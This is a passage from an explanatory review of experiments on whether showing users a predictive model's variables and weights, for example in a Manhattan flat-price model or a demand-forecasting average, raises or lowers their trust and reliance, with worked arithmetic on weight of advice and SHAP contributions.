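# Does showing users a model's variables and weights raise or lower their trust in its predictions?

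## What users are shown, and how their trust is measured

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as the selling price of a flat or the number of bicycles a city will rent out in a given hour. The person who receives the estimate can usually adopt, adjust or ignore it. The tool's designer can show that person only the prediction, or can also list the variables (features), which are the pieces of information the model takes in, and how heavily the model weights each one. Since about 2016, researchers have run controlled experiments on whether showing the variables and weights makes people trust a model more.

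*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the usual argument for disclosure. People tend to know something about the subject already, and they can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. This argument doesn't imply that disclosure should raise trust in general, because the effect depends on the reasons shown. A doctor has some reason to believe a flu diagnosis based on sneezing and a headache, but has reason to reject one based on the patient's ID number.

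### A model small enough to work by hand

In a linear model, each variable has a weight (coefficient), the number by which the model multiplies it. The prediction is the sum of these products plus a constant:

prediction = constant + weight₁ × variable₁ + weight₂ × variable₂ + …

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted such a model to flats sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015, and used it to test how people treat a model whose workings they can see. The smaller of their two models uses only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. An earlier version of the paper, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), reprints the participants' instructions, in which each bathroom is worth $350,000 and the model subtracts an "adjustment factor" of $260,000 at the end. The weight on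 floor area follows from two of the model's predictions for one-bathroom flats, $840,000 for 750 square feet and $640,000 for 550. The extra 200 square feet add $200,000, or $1,000 per square foot.

Now take a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000, so users saw $1.5 million.

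The model's prediction of $1.5 million is far too high for such a flat, which is why the researchers invented it. A weight gives the change in the prediction when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The model therefore adds $350,000 each for the second and third bathrooms, even though they have to take space from the other rooms in the same 726 square feet. With one bathroom, it would have priced the flat at $816,000. Someone who can see the weights has, in principle, enough information to find the fault, while someone who sees only the prediction has to rely on their sense of the market.

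Weights are also easy to misread. The weight on bathrooms is 350 times the weight on floor area, mostly because of the units. In another test flat, with two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, the bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price and the floor area adds $1,530,000. If the researchers had measured area in square metres, its weight would have been about $10,800 and every prediction would have stayed the same.

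### Levels of disclosure

In these experiments, users shown a "black-box" model can often still see which variables it uses. On the black-box screen of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, arrows ran from the values of the variables into a box labelled "model", and only the weights were missing. Users could also work out which facts the model ignored, since the screen listed eight facts about every flat, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway, while the smaller model used two. A fact that helps to predict the outcome and that the user knows but the model does not use is private information, and it can be a good reason to depart from a prediction. The variable names did not show whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. For example, users could not tell from the word "bathrooms" that the model adds as much for a third bathroom as for the first.

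**Global weights.** In a clear model, users see both the variables and their weights. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) call an explanation global if it covers which variables matter to a model in aggregate, and local if it covers which variables matter to one particular decision. For a linear model, the list of weights is the most complete global explanation possible, because a user can calculate every prediction from it. A ranking of the variables is also a global explanation, but a much less complete one, because a user can't calculate a price from it. Even the full list of weights doesn't show how accurate a model is. For example, the flat-price model accounts for 82% of the variation in prices, but nobody could work out that figure from its weights.

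**Curves.** A straight-line weight is a poor description of many relationships. Warmer weather brings out cyclists up to a point, and then it may not. A generalized additive model replaces each product of weight and variable with a function of that variable:

prediction = constant + f₁(variable₁) + f₂(variable₂) + …

Each function can be curved, and a designer can plot each one separately. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, built a model of this type to predict hourly bicycle rentals from six variables, including temperature, humidity and time of day, and showed the plots to some of their participants. (Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than the person does.) The plots still show the whole model, so a user can read one height off each and add them up to get the prediction, at least roughly.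 However, curves give users more to take in, and the formula does not let the effect of one variable depend on another. For example, a model of this form cannot represent rain putting off commuters less than it puts off Sunday riders.

**Local contributions.** Many accurate models are too complicated to display usefully, so designers use methods that explain one prediction at a time. The two best known are LIME and SHAP.

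LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, starts from the case in question and generates many altered copies, each with some components removed. It runs the complicated model f on every copy and records the predictions. Then it fits a small linear model g to those predictions, with copies close to the original case counting for more than distant ones. The model g is chosen to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, for instance a cap on the number of variables. The user sees only the weights of g, not f itself.

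SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It begins with a base value, the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the case, and divides the gap between the base value and the actual prediction among the variables. To find a variable's share, imagine revealing the variables one by one and noting how far the expected prediction moves when this one comes up. SHAP averages that movement over every possible order of revealing them. The rule is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides the proceeds of joint work among the players. For a linear model with independent variables it shrinks to something very simple:

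contribution = weight × (value − average value)

The table shows how much each variable contributes to the model's prediction for the three-bathroom flat, using two comparisons. The first is with the ten flats on which participants practised, which average 1.2 bathrooms and 902 square feet. The model's average prediction for them is $1,062,000. The second is with an imaginary flat that has no bathrooms and no floor area.

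| | Compared with zero | Compared with the average practice flat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −$260,000 | $1,062,000 |
| Three bathrooms | +$1,050,000 | +$630,000 |
| 726 square feet | +$726,000 | −$176,000 |
| Prediction | $1,516,000 | $1,516,000 |

The model, the flat and the price are the same in both columns, yet floor area pushes the price up in one and down in the other. Both columns are correct answers to different questions, and a user who sees only one may not know which question it was. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues more generally that every method of this family depends on assumptions, such as the choice of reference case. Two methods often rank the variables behind the same prediction differently, and the survey cites a proof that no method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

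Users can at least check the arithmetic of a linear model, but LIME and SHAP only summarise a complicated model that stays hidden. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and that a complex model needs a simpler approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues add that an explanation can be faithful near one case and wrong about the model as a whole. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. In the experiments, then, a user who finds a weight absurd in a clear model is reacting to the model itself, while a user who finds a contribution absurd in a SHAP chart may be reacting to a fault in the model, in the approximation or in an unstated choice of reference case.

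### Trust, reliance and relying at the right moments

Researchers measure several things they call trust. Stated trust is the confidence users report, usually on a rating scale. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, asked participants after each prediction to rate on a five-point scale how confident they were that the model "got it right". Reliance is how far users' own decisions follow the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

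Trust and reliance can differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that one person may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them, while another may distrust a system but have to use it. Trust ratings also depend on whether users are asked about one prediction or the whole model, since a user can doubt the $1.5 million estimate for the three-bathroom flat and still think the model is good.

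How to measure reliance depends on the task. Some studies offer a single choice between using the model and going without it. Where the answer is yes or no, researchers often count how many users switch to the model's answer after seeing it. For numerical estimates, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, the measure that carries over is the weight of advice:

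weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose a user first values a flat at $1.0 million, then sees that the model predicts $1.2 million, and settles on $1.1 million. The user has moved $0.1 million of a possible $0.2 million towards the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A user who ignores the model scores 0 and one who adopts its prediction scores 1.

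A simpler measure is the distance between the final estimate and the prediction, but it doesn't distinguish users who moved toward the prediction from those who already held the same final estimate. A user who estimated $1.1 million from the start and didn't change ends up as close to the prediction as the user who moved there from $1.0 million. The weight of advice is 0 for the first user and 0.5 for the second.

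The formula divides by zero if the first estimate already equals the prediction, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out of their averages. If the two are merely close, a small change in the user's estimate produces a huge score. Because the formula uses absolute values, a user who drops from $1.0 million to $0.9 million after seeing the prediction also gets 0.5, despite moving away from it. Ahn and colleagues keep the signs, which allows scores below 0 for users who go against the advice, and they also allow scores above 1 for users who overshoot it.

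None of this shows whether following the model was a good idea. A user who fully adopts a prediction has a weight of advice of 1, whether the prediction is accurate or not. In the apartment experiments, the model predicted $1.7 million for a two-bedroom, two-bathroom flat that sold for $1.7 million. A user who first guessed $1.4 million and then adopted the prediction would have eliminated an error of $300,000. For a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the smaller model predicted $1.2 million, but it sold for about $650,000. Adopting that prediction after first guessing $800,000 would have increased a user's error from about $150,000 to about $550,000.

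Calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports adherence when the AI is right separately from override when it is wrong. One combined score is not enough, because it can rise even when users get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and users follow it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They follow good advice 48 times and override bad advice 8 times, which makes 56 good decisions. If a new display raises the rate of following to 70% for right and wrong advice alike, good decisions rise to 62, but users override only 6 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8.

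Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter count, in use since 2023, that includes only cases where the user's first answer conflicts with the advice and one of the two is correct. If both were right from the start, their agreement can't be used to assess the user's judgment. This count requires recording the user's answer before the advice appears, which 20 of the 22 studies in their review did.

Ahn and colleagues chose the weight of advice over calibration as their measure of trust because calibration mixes the user's behaviour with the model's accuracy. A person who follows every prediction looks well calibrated when the model is good and gullible when it is bad, even though their behaviour is the same. This objection seems right for measuring trust. But someone deciding whether to show users the model's weights cares about something close to that mixture, so it makes sense to want both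 measures.

### Why the predictions have to stay the same

Suppose a company compares a simple model with visible weights to a complicated one with hidden weights, and finds that users follow the simple one more. Users may have liked seeing the weights, or the simple model may have happened to make more plausible predictions on the cases they saw. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because both the display and the predictions differed.

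A fair test keeps the cases and predictions the same, changes only what appears around them, and randomly assigns people to screens. Ahn and colleagues gave everyone the same AI predictions about whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also wanted to vary the number of variables, which made it harder to keep the predictions the same. They built the eight-variable model by reusing the two-variable model's constant and its weights for bathrooms and floor area, then fitting only the other six weights. For ordinary test flats, they chose ones where the two models' predictions matched after rounding. For example, the small model predicts $1,516,000 for the three-bathroom flat and the large one predicts $1,475,960, so both predictions appear on the screen as $1.5 million.

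First estimates need the same protection. A person who has studied a clear model on one flat may apply its weights to the next, so their first estimate starts closer to the model's prediction and distorts the weight of advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore collected every first estimate in their weight-of-advice experiment before showing anyone the model.

An experiment that keeps the predictions the same on every screen isolates the effect of showing the variables and weights. It doesn't measure the effect of changing the model, which a firm may have to do outside the laboratory if it wants to show its weights. The firm may need to replace a complicated model with a simpler one, and the two will seldom make the same predictions. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of visibility must also use screens with the same number of variables. If a clear two-variable model is compared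 with a black-box eight-variable model, any difference could come from the visibility of the weights or the number of variables.

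## The case that showing the weights raises trust

The case for showing the weights rests on the claim that people hesitate to accept a prediction partly because they can't follow how the model arrived at it. Someone who sees that the flat-price model adds $1,000 per square foot can compare that weight with what they think floor area costs on the Upper West Side. If the two are close, they have a reason to accept the prediction that the predicted price alone wouldn't give them.

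### Why people might trust a model they can follow

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared people with a recommender system at predicting which jokes someone else would find funny, a task that ought to favour people. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a summary of the press coverage. The system predicted people's tastes better than strangers, friends or family did, but people were still averse to relying on it. Yeomans and colleagues trace part of this aversion to a belief that human recommending is easier to understand. It is probably harder to understand than people believe, since few could explain how they know what will make their spouse laugh. But if the belief drives the aversion, people should be less averse to a system that feels easier to understand.

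*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports that people were about equally divided when simply asked to choose between a human and an algorithm. Once they learned something about the algorithm, a significant number shifted towards it, though many others kept their original preference.

Users may also want a model to reason roughly as they do. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020) covers 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 and sorts the proposed causes and cures of algorithm aversion into five themes. One is cognitive compatibility, roughly the fit between how a person thinks about a problem and how the algorithm handles it. Others include decision autonomy and incentives, so compatibility probably doesn't explain all of the aversion. A linear model may well fit how people think, because many would price a flat by starting from its size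 and adding something for the extras. Users can only notice the fit if they can see the rule, but then they can also notice a misfit, so they should lose trust when a weight looks wrong to them.

An explanation might also preserve some trust when the result is unwelcome. According to procedural justice theory, people can be satisfied with a poor outcome as long as they consider the procedure behind it just, and they can hardly judge a procedure that nobody has described to them.

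Rudin, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of interpretable models (models simple enough for people to read directly), holds only part of this view. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were transparent, a judge could see the omission and consider the seriousness of the crime alongside the score, with less need to doubt the score as a whole.

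Rudin's writing on trust is mostly about explanations that only approximate a model. She argues that if one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, users can trust neither the explanations nor the model behind them. This is a reason to prefer real weights to a LIME chart, but it doesn't predict that people will trust a model more once they see its weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, rejects that prediction as a general rule. It says interpretable models "do not necessarily create or enable trust" and could also enable distrust, because they let users decide whether to trust them.

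Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, defend the common claim that explainability fosters trust. They treat trust as "anti-monitoring", which roughly means relying on a system without monitoring it. Explanations can help justify the belief that a system is trustworthy, and a user who holds that belief has less need to monitor it. Like Rudin's, this argument is about when trust is justified, and people may or may not behave accordingly.

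### Students who got a lower grade than they expected

The experiment that best fits the case took place in an online course. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners who had written an essay, graded it themselves and then received a grade from their fellow students. An algorithm had adjusted the students' grades, because some graders are harsher or less careful than others. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three levels of disclosure:

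- The least informative page gave the grade and stated that it came from the learner's peers.
- The middle page added that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- The fullest page added the raw grades from the individual peers and showed how the algorithm had adjusted them.

On the same page, learners answered four questions: how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner gave their own essay.

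| What learners saw | Mean trust, grade about as expected | Mean trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only (39 learners) | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure (34) | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and raw peer grades (30) | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among the disappointed learners, trust was 0.70 points higher with the explanation than without it. When the raw grades were added, trust was 0.95 points lower than with the explanation alone, and slightly lower than with no explanation. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people, or may have drawn their attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the grade. Learners did rate their understanding lower with the raw grades than with the explanation alone, which is consistent with confusion.

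This supports the idea that giving a reason softens bad news, but it is little evidence that showing the weights raises trust. The explanation that worked mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have checked. It assured them that somebody had dealt with the unfair graders. The gain disappeared on the page that came closest to showing the workings, which laid out the inputs and the adjustments.

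The result is also less solid than its fame suggests. The effect of disclosure differed between disappointed and satisfied learners with p = 0.035, in groups of 30 to 39 that Kizilcec then split in two. Across all learners, the level of disclosure didn't significantly affect trust (p = 0.42). The gap between the two kinds of learner closed because disappointed learners scored higher with the explanation and satisfied learners scored lower (3.70, compared with 4.18 without it). Kizilcec treats the satisfied learners' trust as unchanged, and with so few people the drop may well be chance, but these figures don't show that the explanation raises trust on average. One of the four questions behind the trust score is also about understanding, so an explanation could raise the score through that question alone.

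### People agree more often with an AI that gives reasons

Kizilcec recorded only what learners reported, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that recorded what 1,626 participants did. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw reasons, either highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer (for reviews) or short written justifications (for logic questions). The AI got 84% of the reviews right, about as many as people managed alone. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

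When Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words behind the AI's chosen answer, people's accuracy rose on the beer reviews that the AI got right and fell on the ones it got wrong. This is what we would expect if reasons make people agree with the AI more often whether or not it is right. The two changes nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 88%, compared with 89% for the confidence score alone. The logic questions gave a similar pattern. The book reviews fit this pattern only partly, because the highlights improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and the researchers suspect that they learned to rely on it less.

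So reasons can increase reliance, and here they did so when added to a confidence score. Participants' opinions of the AI changed much less than their behaviour. Most of the groups that saw reasons rated its help only marginally more useful than the comparison group did. Kizilcec cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which explaining why a system made its recommendations led people to accept more of them without trusting the system more.

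The main experiment used LIME to explain a neural network, while a pilot used a logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum into a probability. In the pilot, 150 people judged 50 beer reviews with the model's help. In two of the three groups, highlights based on the model's own weights marked the most influential words. People again relied on the model more, including when it was wrong. This is probably the study's most direct evidence that showing people something derived from weights makes them follow a model.

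Unlike weights, however, the highlights only showed participants which words mattered in one review and did not give them a rule they could apply to the next. Reliance also increased less when the researchers highlighted the words that counted towards the opposite answer as well, presumably because people then considered that answer. A full list of weights is more like this two-sided display than the one-sided one, because it includes both positive and negative weights, as well as the variables that the user thinks the model has overrated.

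*Trust in AI* (2022) cites two more results in which understanding a system raised people's trust in it. In one, people were willing to hand more of a task to transparent models than to black-box ones, even when the transparent models performed worse. In the other, from older work on automation, people trusted a system more after learning why it had made errors, even when that trust was unwarranted. Both results support the claim that people trust what they can follow, though the risk of misplaced trust makes it harder for designers to rely on that claim.

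### The average over many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a positive correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract and weak in the body of the paper. "Weak" seems more accurate, since a correlation of 0.2 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If half of a system's users saw an explanation and half didn't, a correlation of 0.2 would mean about a 61% chance that a random user who saw one trusted the system more than a random user who didn't. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

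The studies' results also vary far more than chance would explain. I², the usual measure of this variation, was 78%, which means that sampling error can account for only about a fifth of it. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular display. The earlier work reviewed in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) shows some of this range, with explanations having no effect on trust in recommender and news systems and a positive effect in chatbots.

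Sixty of the 90 studies used surveys, so the average mostly reflects stated trust, and it is unclear how much users' decisions change. When a study asks the same people whether a system is trustworthy and whether it is easy to understand, the direction of cause is also harder to establish, because someone who already likes the system may say yes to both. Randomly assigning people to see an explanation or none avoids this problem, but a correlation pooled from studies of different designs can still have it.

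There is no comparable average for weights alone. The closest is a meta-analysis that measures task performance rather than trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with explained AI advice than with AI advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed the contributions of variables, similar examples, or changes to the case that would have altered the prediction. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. If research on trust has the same problem, the true correlation is more likely to be below 0.2 than above it.

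### Weights in particular, or any explanation at all

Two recent experiments included displays of how much each variable matters. In one, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people reviewed loan applications with an AI's recommendation. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 when participants saw the importance of each variable, and 4.22 when they could question the system. These figures are consistent with the case, but the study had only 15 participants across four conditions, so one enthusiastic person in a group of about four could account for much of the difference.

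*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance directly in a study where 236 people estimated house prices. After earlier rounds with the AI's predictions, participants decided for each house whether they or the AI should set the price. Those who had seen importance scores for the variables chose the AI about as often as those who had seen no explanation. The only group that chose it significantly more often had seen ranges of values, such as how large a house would have to be for the AI to predict a price above some threshold. That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

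The null result for importance scores weakens the case, since it shows that telling users which variables matter can leave their reliance roughly unchanged. It doesn't refute the case, because an importance score reveals much less than a weight does. Röber and colleagues also found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their data don't show that ranges work better than importance scores.

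Another assumption behind this case is that an explanation helps people understand the model. Röber and colleagues tested this by asking participants to guess what the AI would predict for new houses, and none of the explanations made the guesses significantly better. Schuff and colleagues got a similar result from 200 people using a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt to users but not how accurately they predicted its answers. In their analysis, trust was negatively associated with that accuracy. Linear weights might do better on this test, since a patient user can calculate the prediction from them. But if feeling that they understand a model is enough to make users trust it, the weights may not have to be informative, or even shown, to raise trust.

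An old social psychology experiment suggests that a reason may need little content to persuade people. Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. For the same small request, 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

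In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock-up diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten got real ones, which described how the algorithm used her age, weight and height and gave the certainty of each recommendation.

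| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty explanations did nearly as well as the real ones on trust, and the same number of people chose salad with each. This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten people and all the participants had a background in IT. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 0 against 4 about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. In one, the recommended meal was said to give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four people who then chose salad gave the best possible result as their reason. They may have responded to that claim more than to the form of an explanation. Real content may also have added something,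 since six people given real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three given empty ones.

Eiband and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider an empty explanation as a baseline, because an experiment that compares an explanation with nothing can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of having an explanation at all. For the flat-price model, that baseline could be a screen with the prediction and a sentence stating that the model has taken the bathrooms and the floor area into account. If users trusted the clear model more than that screen, the difference would be due to seeing the weights of $350,000 and $1,000.

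## The case that showing the weights lowers trust

Seeing the weights can also lower users' opinion of a model. People who imagined sophisticated software may find out that it calculates an average, and take its predictions less seriously. Others may feel they understand the model well enough to correct it, and overrule predictions they would have accepted if they hadn't seen the weights. People who already have a theory of how the model works may lose confidence in the model when the weights don't fit that theory. Any of these reactions could make users rely on a model less even though its predictions are good.

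### A forecast that turns out to be an average

The cleanest evidence comes from Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*. They recruited 509 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a line chart of a product's demand over ten periods and forecast demand in the eleventh. After ten products, participants learned that an algorithm had also made forecasts, and they could revise their own. They earned more the closer their final forecasts came to actual demand.

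All participants received the same forecasts, but the researchers randomly varied how they described the algorithm. One group of 171 learned only that an algorithm had computed the forecasts. Another 171 read that it averaged demand over the last ten periods, and saw the formula worked through for an example product. The other 167 read that it was a neural network, and saw an explanation of the basic principles and the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast.

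The average is a linear model with ten variables, ten equal weights and no constant:

forecast = 0.1 × demand₁ + 0.1 × demand₂ + … + 0.1 × demand₁₀

The average was also the best possible forecast, because the researchers had generated demand that varied randomly around a fixed mean, with no trend or season. For a product with a mean of 1,000 units, the standard deviation of demand was 300 in a single period but only 300 ÷ √10, or about 95, for the average of ten periods, because high and low periods partly cancel out. The researchers trained the neural network on 100,000 similar histories. There was presumably little else to learn from them, and the network's forecasts for the ten products matched the average.

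| | No description | Average of ten periods | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood how the algorithm derived its recommendations" (1–7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Expected the recommendations to be valuable (1–7) | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.47 |
| Weight of advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Error of final forecasts (units from mean demand) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People followed the algorithm least when it was described as an average, even though they understood that description best. Compared with no description, telling people it was an average lowered the weight of advice by 12.8 percentage points (p < 0.001) and made their final forecasts 21% less accurate. Describing it as a neural network raised the weight of advice by 6.3 points (p = 0.019) but did not significantly change accuracy. All three groups would have done far better by copying the algorithm, which had an error of 66 units.

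Since the predictions were identical and the researchers collected every first estimate before mentioning the algorithm, the differences in reliance should come from the descriptions. What people disliked about the average is less clear. Perhaps people who got no description assumed the algorithm used other data, such as information about customers, and the description ruled this out, although people who read that the neural network also used only the demand history followed it more. Some participants may have objected to the weights themselves, because it is natural to think that recent periods should count more than old ones. The experiment can't separate that objection from disappointment at how simple the model was.

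The participants were also unusually careful readers, because the researchers excluded 626 of the 1,146 people who reached the comprehension questions for failing them on the first attempt. Users who only skim a description have less chance to be disappointed by it.

### How simple is too simple

Haubitz and colleagues asked the two groups that had received a description of the algorithm whether its complexity suited the task. On a scale from 1 (much less complex than appropriate) to 7 (much more complex than appropriate), with 4 meaning appropriate, the averaging algorithm scored 3.02 and the neural network 4.55.

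They then fitted a line relating these ratings to the weight of advice, letting it bend at the one point that best fit the data, which was 4. Below 4, the weight of advice was about 15 percentage points lower for each step towards "too simple". Above 4, the line was nearly flat, at 1.4 points per step (p = 0.395), so people who found the algorithm needlessly complicated followed it about as much as people who thought it was right for the job.

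Once the analysis included these ratings, the description someone had read made little difference. A few people found even the neural network too simple, and they discounted its advice as well. This suggests that whether a model seems too simple depends on what the user expects, so the same list of weights could disappoint one person and satisfy another. Haubitz and colleagues cite a survey in which Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what algorithms do. About 42% described a set of mathematical equations, 26% a step-by-step procedure, and only 14% a single formula or piece of logic. An average is a single formula, so it is probably simpler than what most people picture.

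The slope is weaker evidence than the comparison between descriptions, because participants rated the complexity after making their final forecasts. Someone who ignored the advice for another reason, such as confidence in their own forecast, could have called the algorithm too simple to justify ignoring it. Participants' answers about whether the recommendations would be valuable give some support to the disappointment explanation. In the researchers' analysis, lower expected value accounted for about 5 of the 13 points by which revealing the average reduced the weight of advice, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

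In the 2022 journal version, also called *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues conclude from a set of experiments that reliance depends on how appropriate people find the algorithm's complexity, not on the algorithm itself. They call the pattern a "plateau curve" because reliance rises as the algorithm seems less simple, then levels off. They are also more cautious about complex algorithms than in the 2021 paper. The 2021 abstract said that revealing these algorithms increases the use of their advice, while the 2022 abstract says only that managers needn't worry about revealing them. An earlier conference paper, *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020), reported that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm improved understanding but reduced both performance and the use of its advice. All three papers come from one team, so they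 are not independent confirmations.

### Students who asked for an explanation

The team became interested in the question while building a spare-parts tool for an equipment manufacturer. The company chose to explain to its planners how the tool worked because it expected them to follow the recommendations more closely. When Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 undergraduates in an operations management class about such tools, 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm reached its advice.

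In October 2019 the researchers ran an experiment in the same class, with 541 students. In each of 15 rounds, the students chose which bicycle parts to take on a repair job without exceeding a weight limit. Each job would need exactly one of 15 parts, and the students knew each part's weight and the probability that the job would need it. An algorithm suggested a selection by dividing each part's probability by its weight, then picking the parts with the highest ratios until nothing more would fit.

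Students who got no explanation adopted the whole selection 76.9% of the time. Those who had the method explained did so 7.6 percentage points less often, with a standard error of 3 points. They also reported less trust, rating the algorithm as less competent (5.3 versus 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and less reliable (4.6 versus 5.0).

This result fits the simplicity account less neatly. Students rated the algorithm about equally understandable with the explanation (5.2) and without it (5.3), so the explanation can't have disappointed them by making the algorithm seem easier to follow. They may instead have noticed that the method can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One part weighs 6 kilograms and has a 30% chance of being the one needed, while two others weigh 5 kilograms each and have a 20% chance each. The algorithm takes the heavy part because it offers the highest chance per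 kilogram (5%, against 4% for the others), which leaves no room for either lighter part. The two lighter parts together would have covered 40% of jobs. In the experiment the algorithm's selections were always optimal, but a student who knew only the method couldn't be sure of that.

The groups were also uneven, with 303 students getting no explanation and 238 getting one. Haubitz and colleagues don't explain how they divided the class, and tossing a coin for each student would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The 2020 experiment with 509 people is the better test.

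### Users who think they can correct the model

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field study at Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where employees called allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. Their working paper, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compares how allocators used two models. For half the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, a linear model with three variables. For the rest, it came from a machine-learning model that the allocators couldn't interpret.

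Allocators accepted more of the recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret, and performed better with it. The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They concluded that the moving average encouraged "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. Brown writes in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the business school MIT Sloan, that allocators who received a surprising recommendation looked for the reason. They often came up with a story about how the inputs had produced the output, and then overruled the model.

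An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a shop sold 12 handbags three weeks ago, then 10, then 2, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.4

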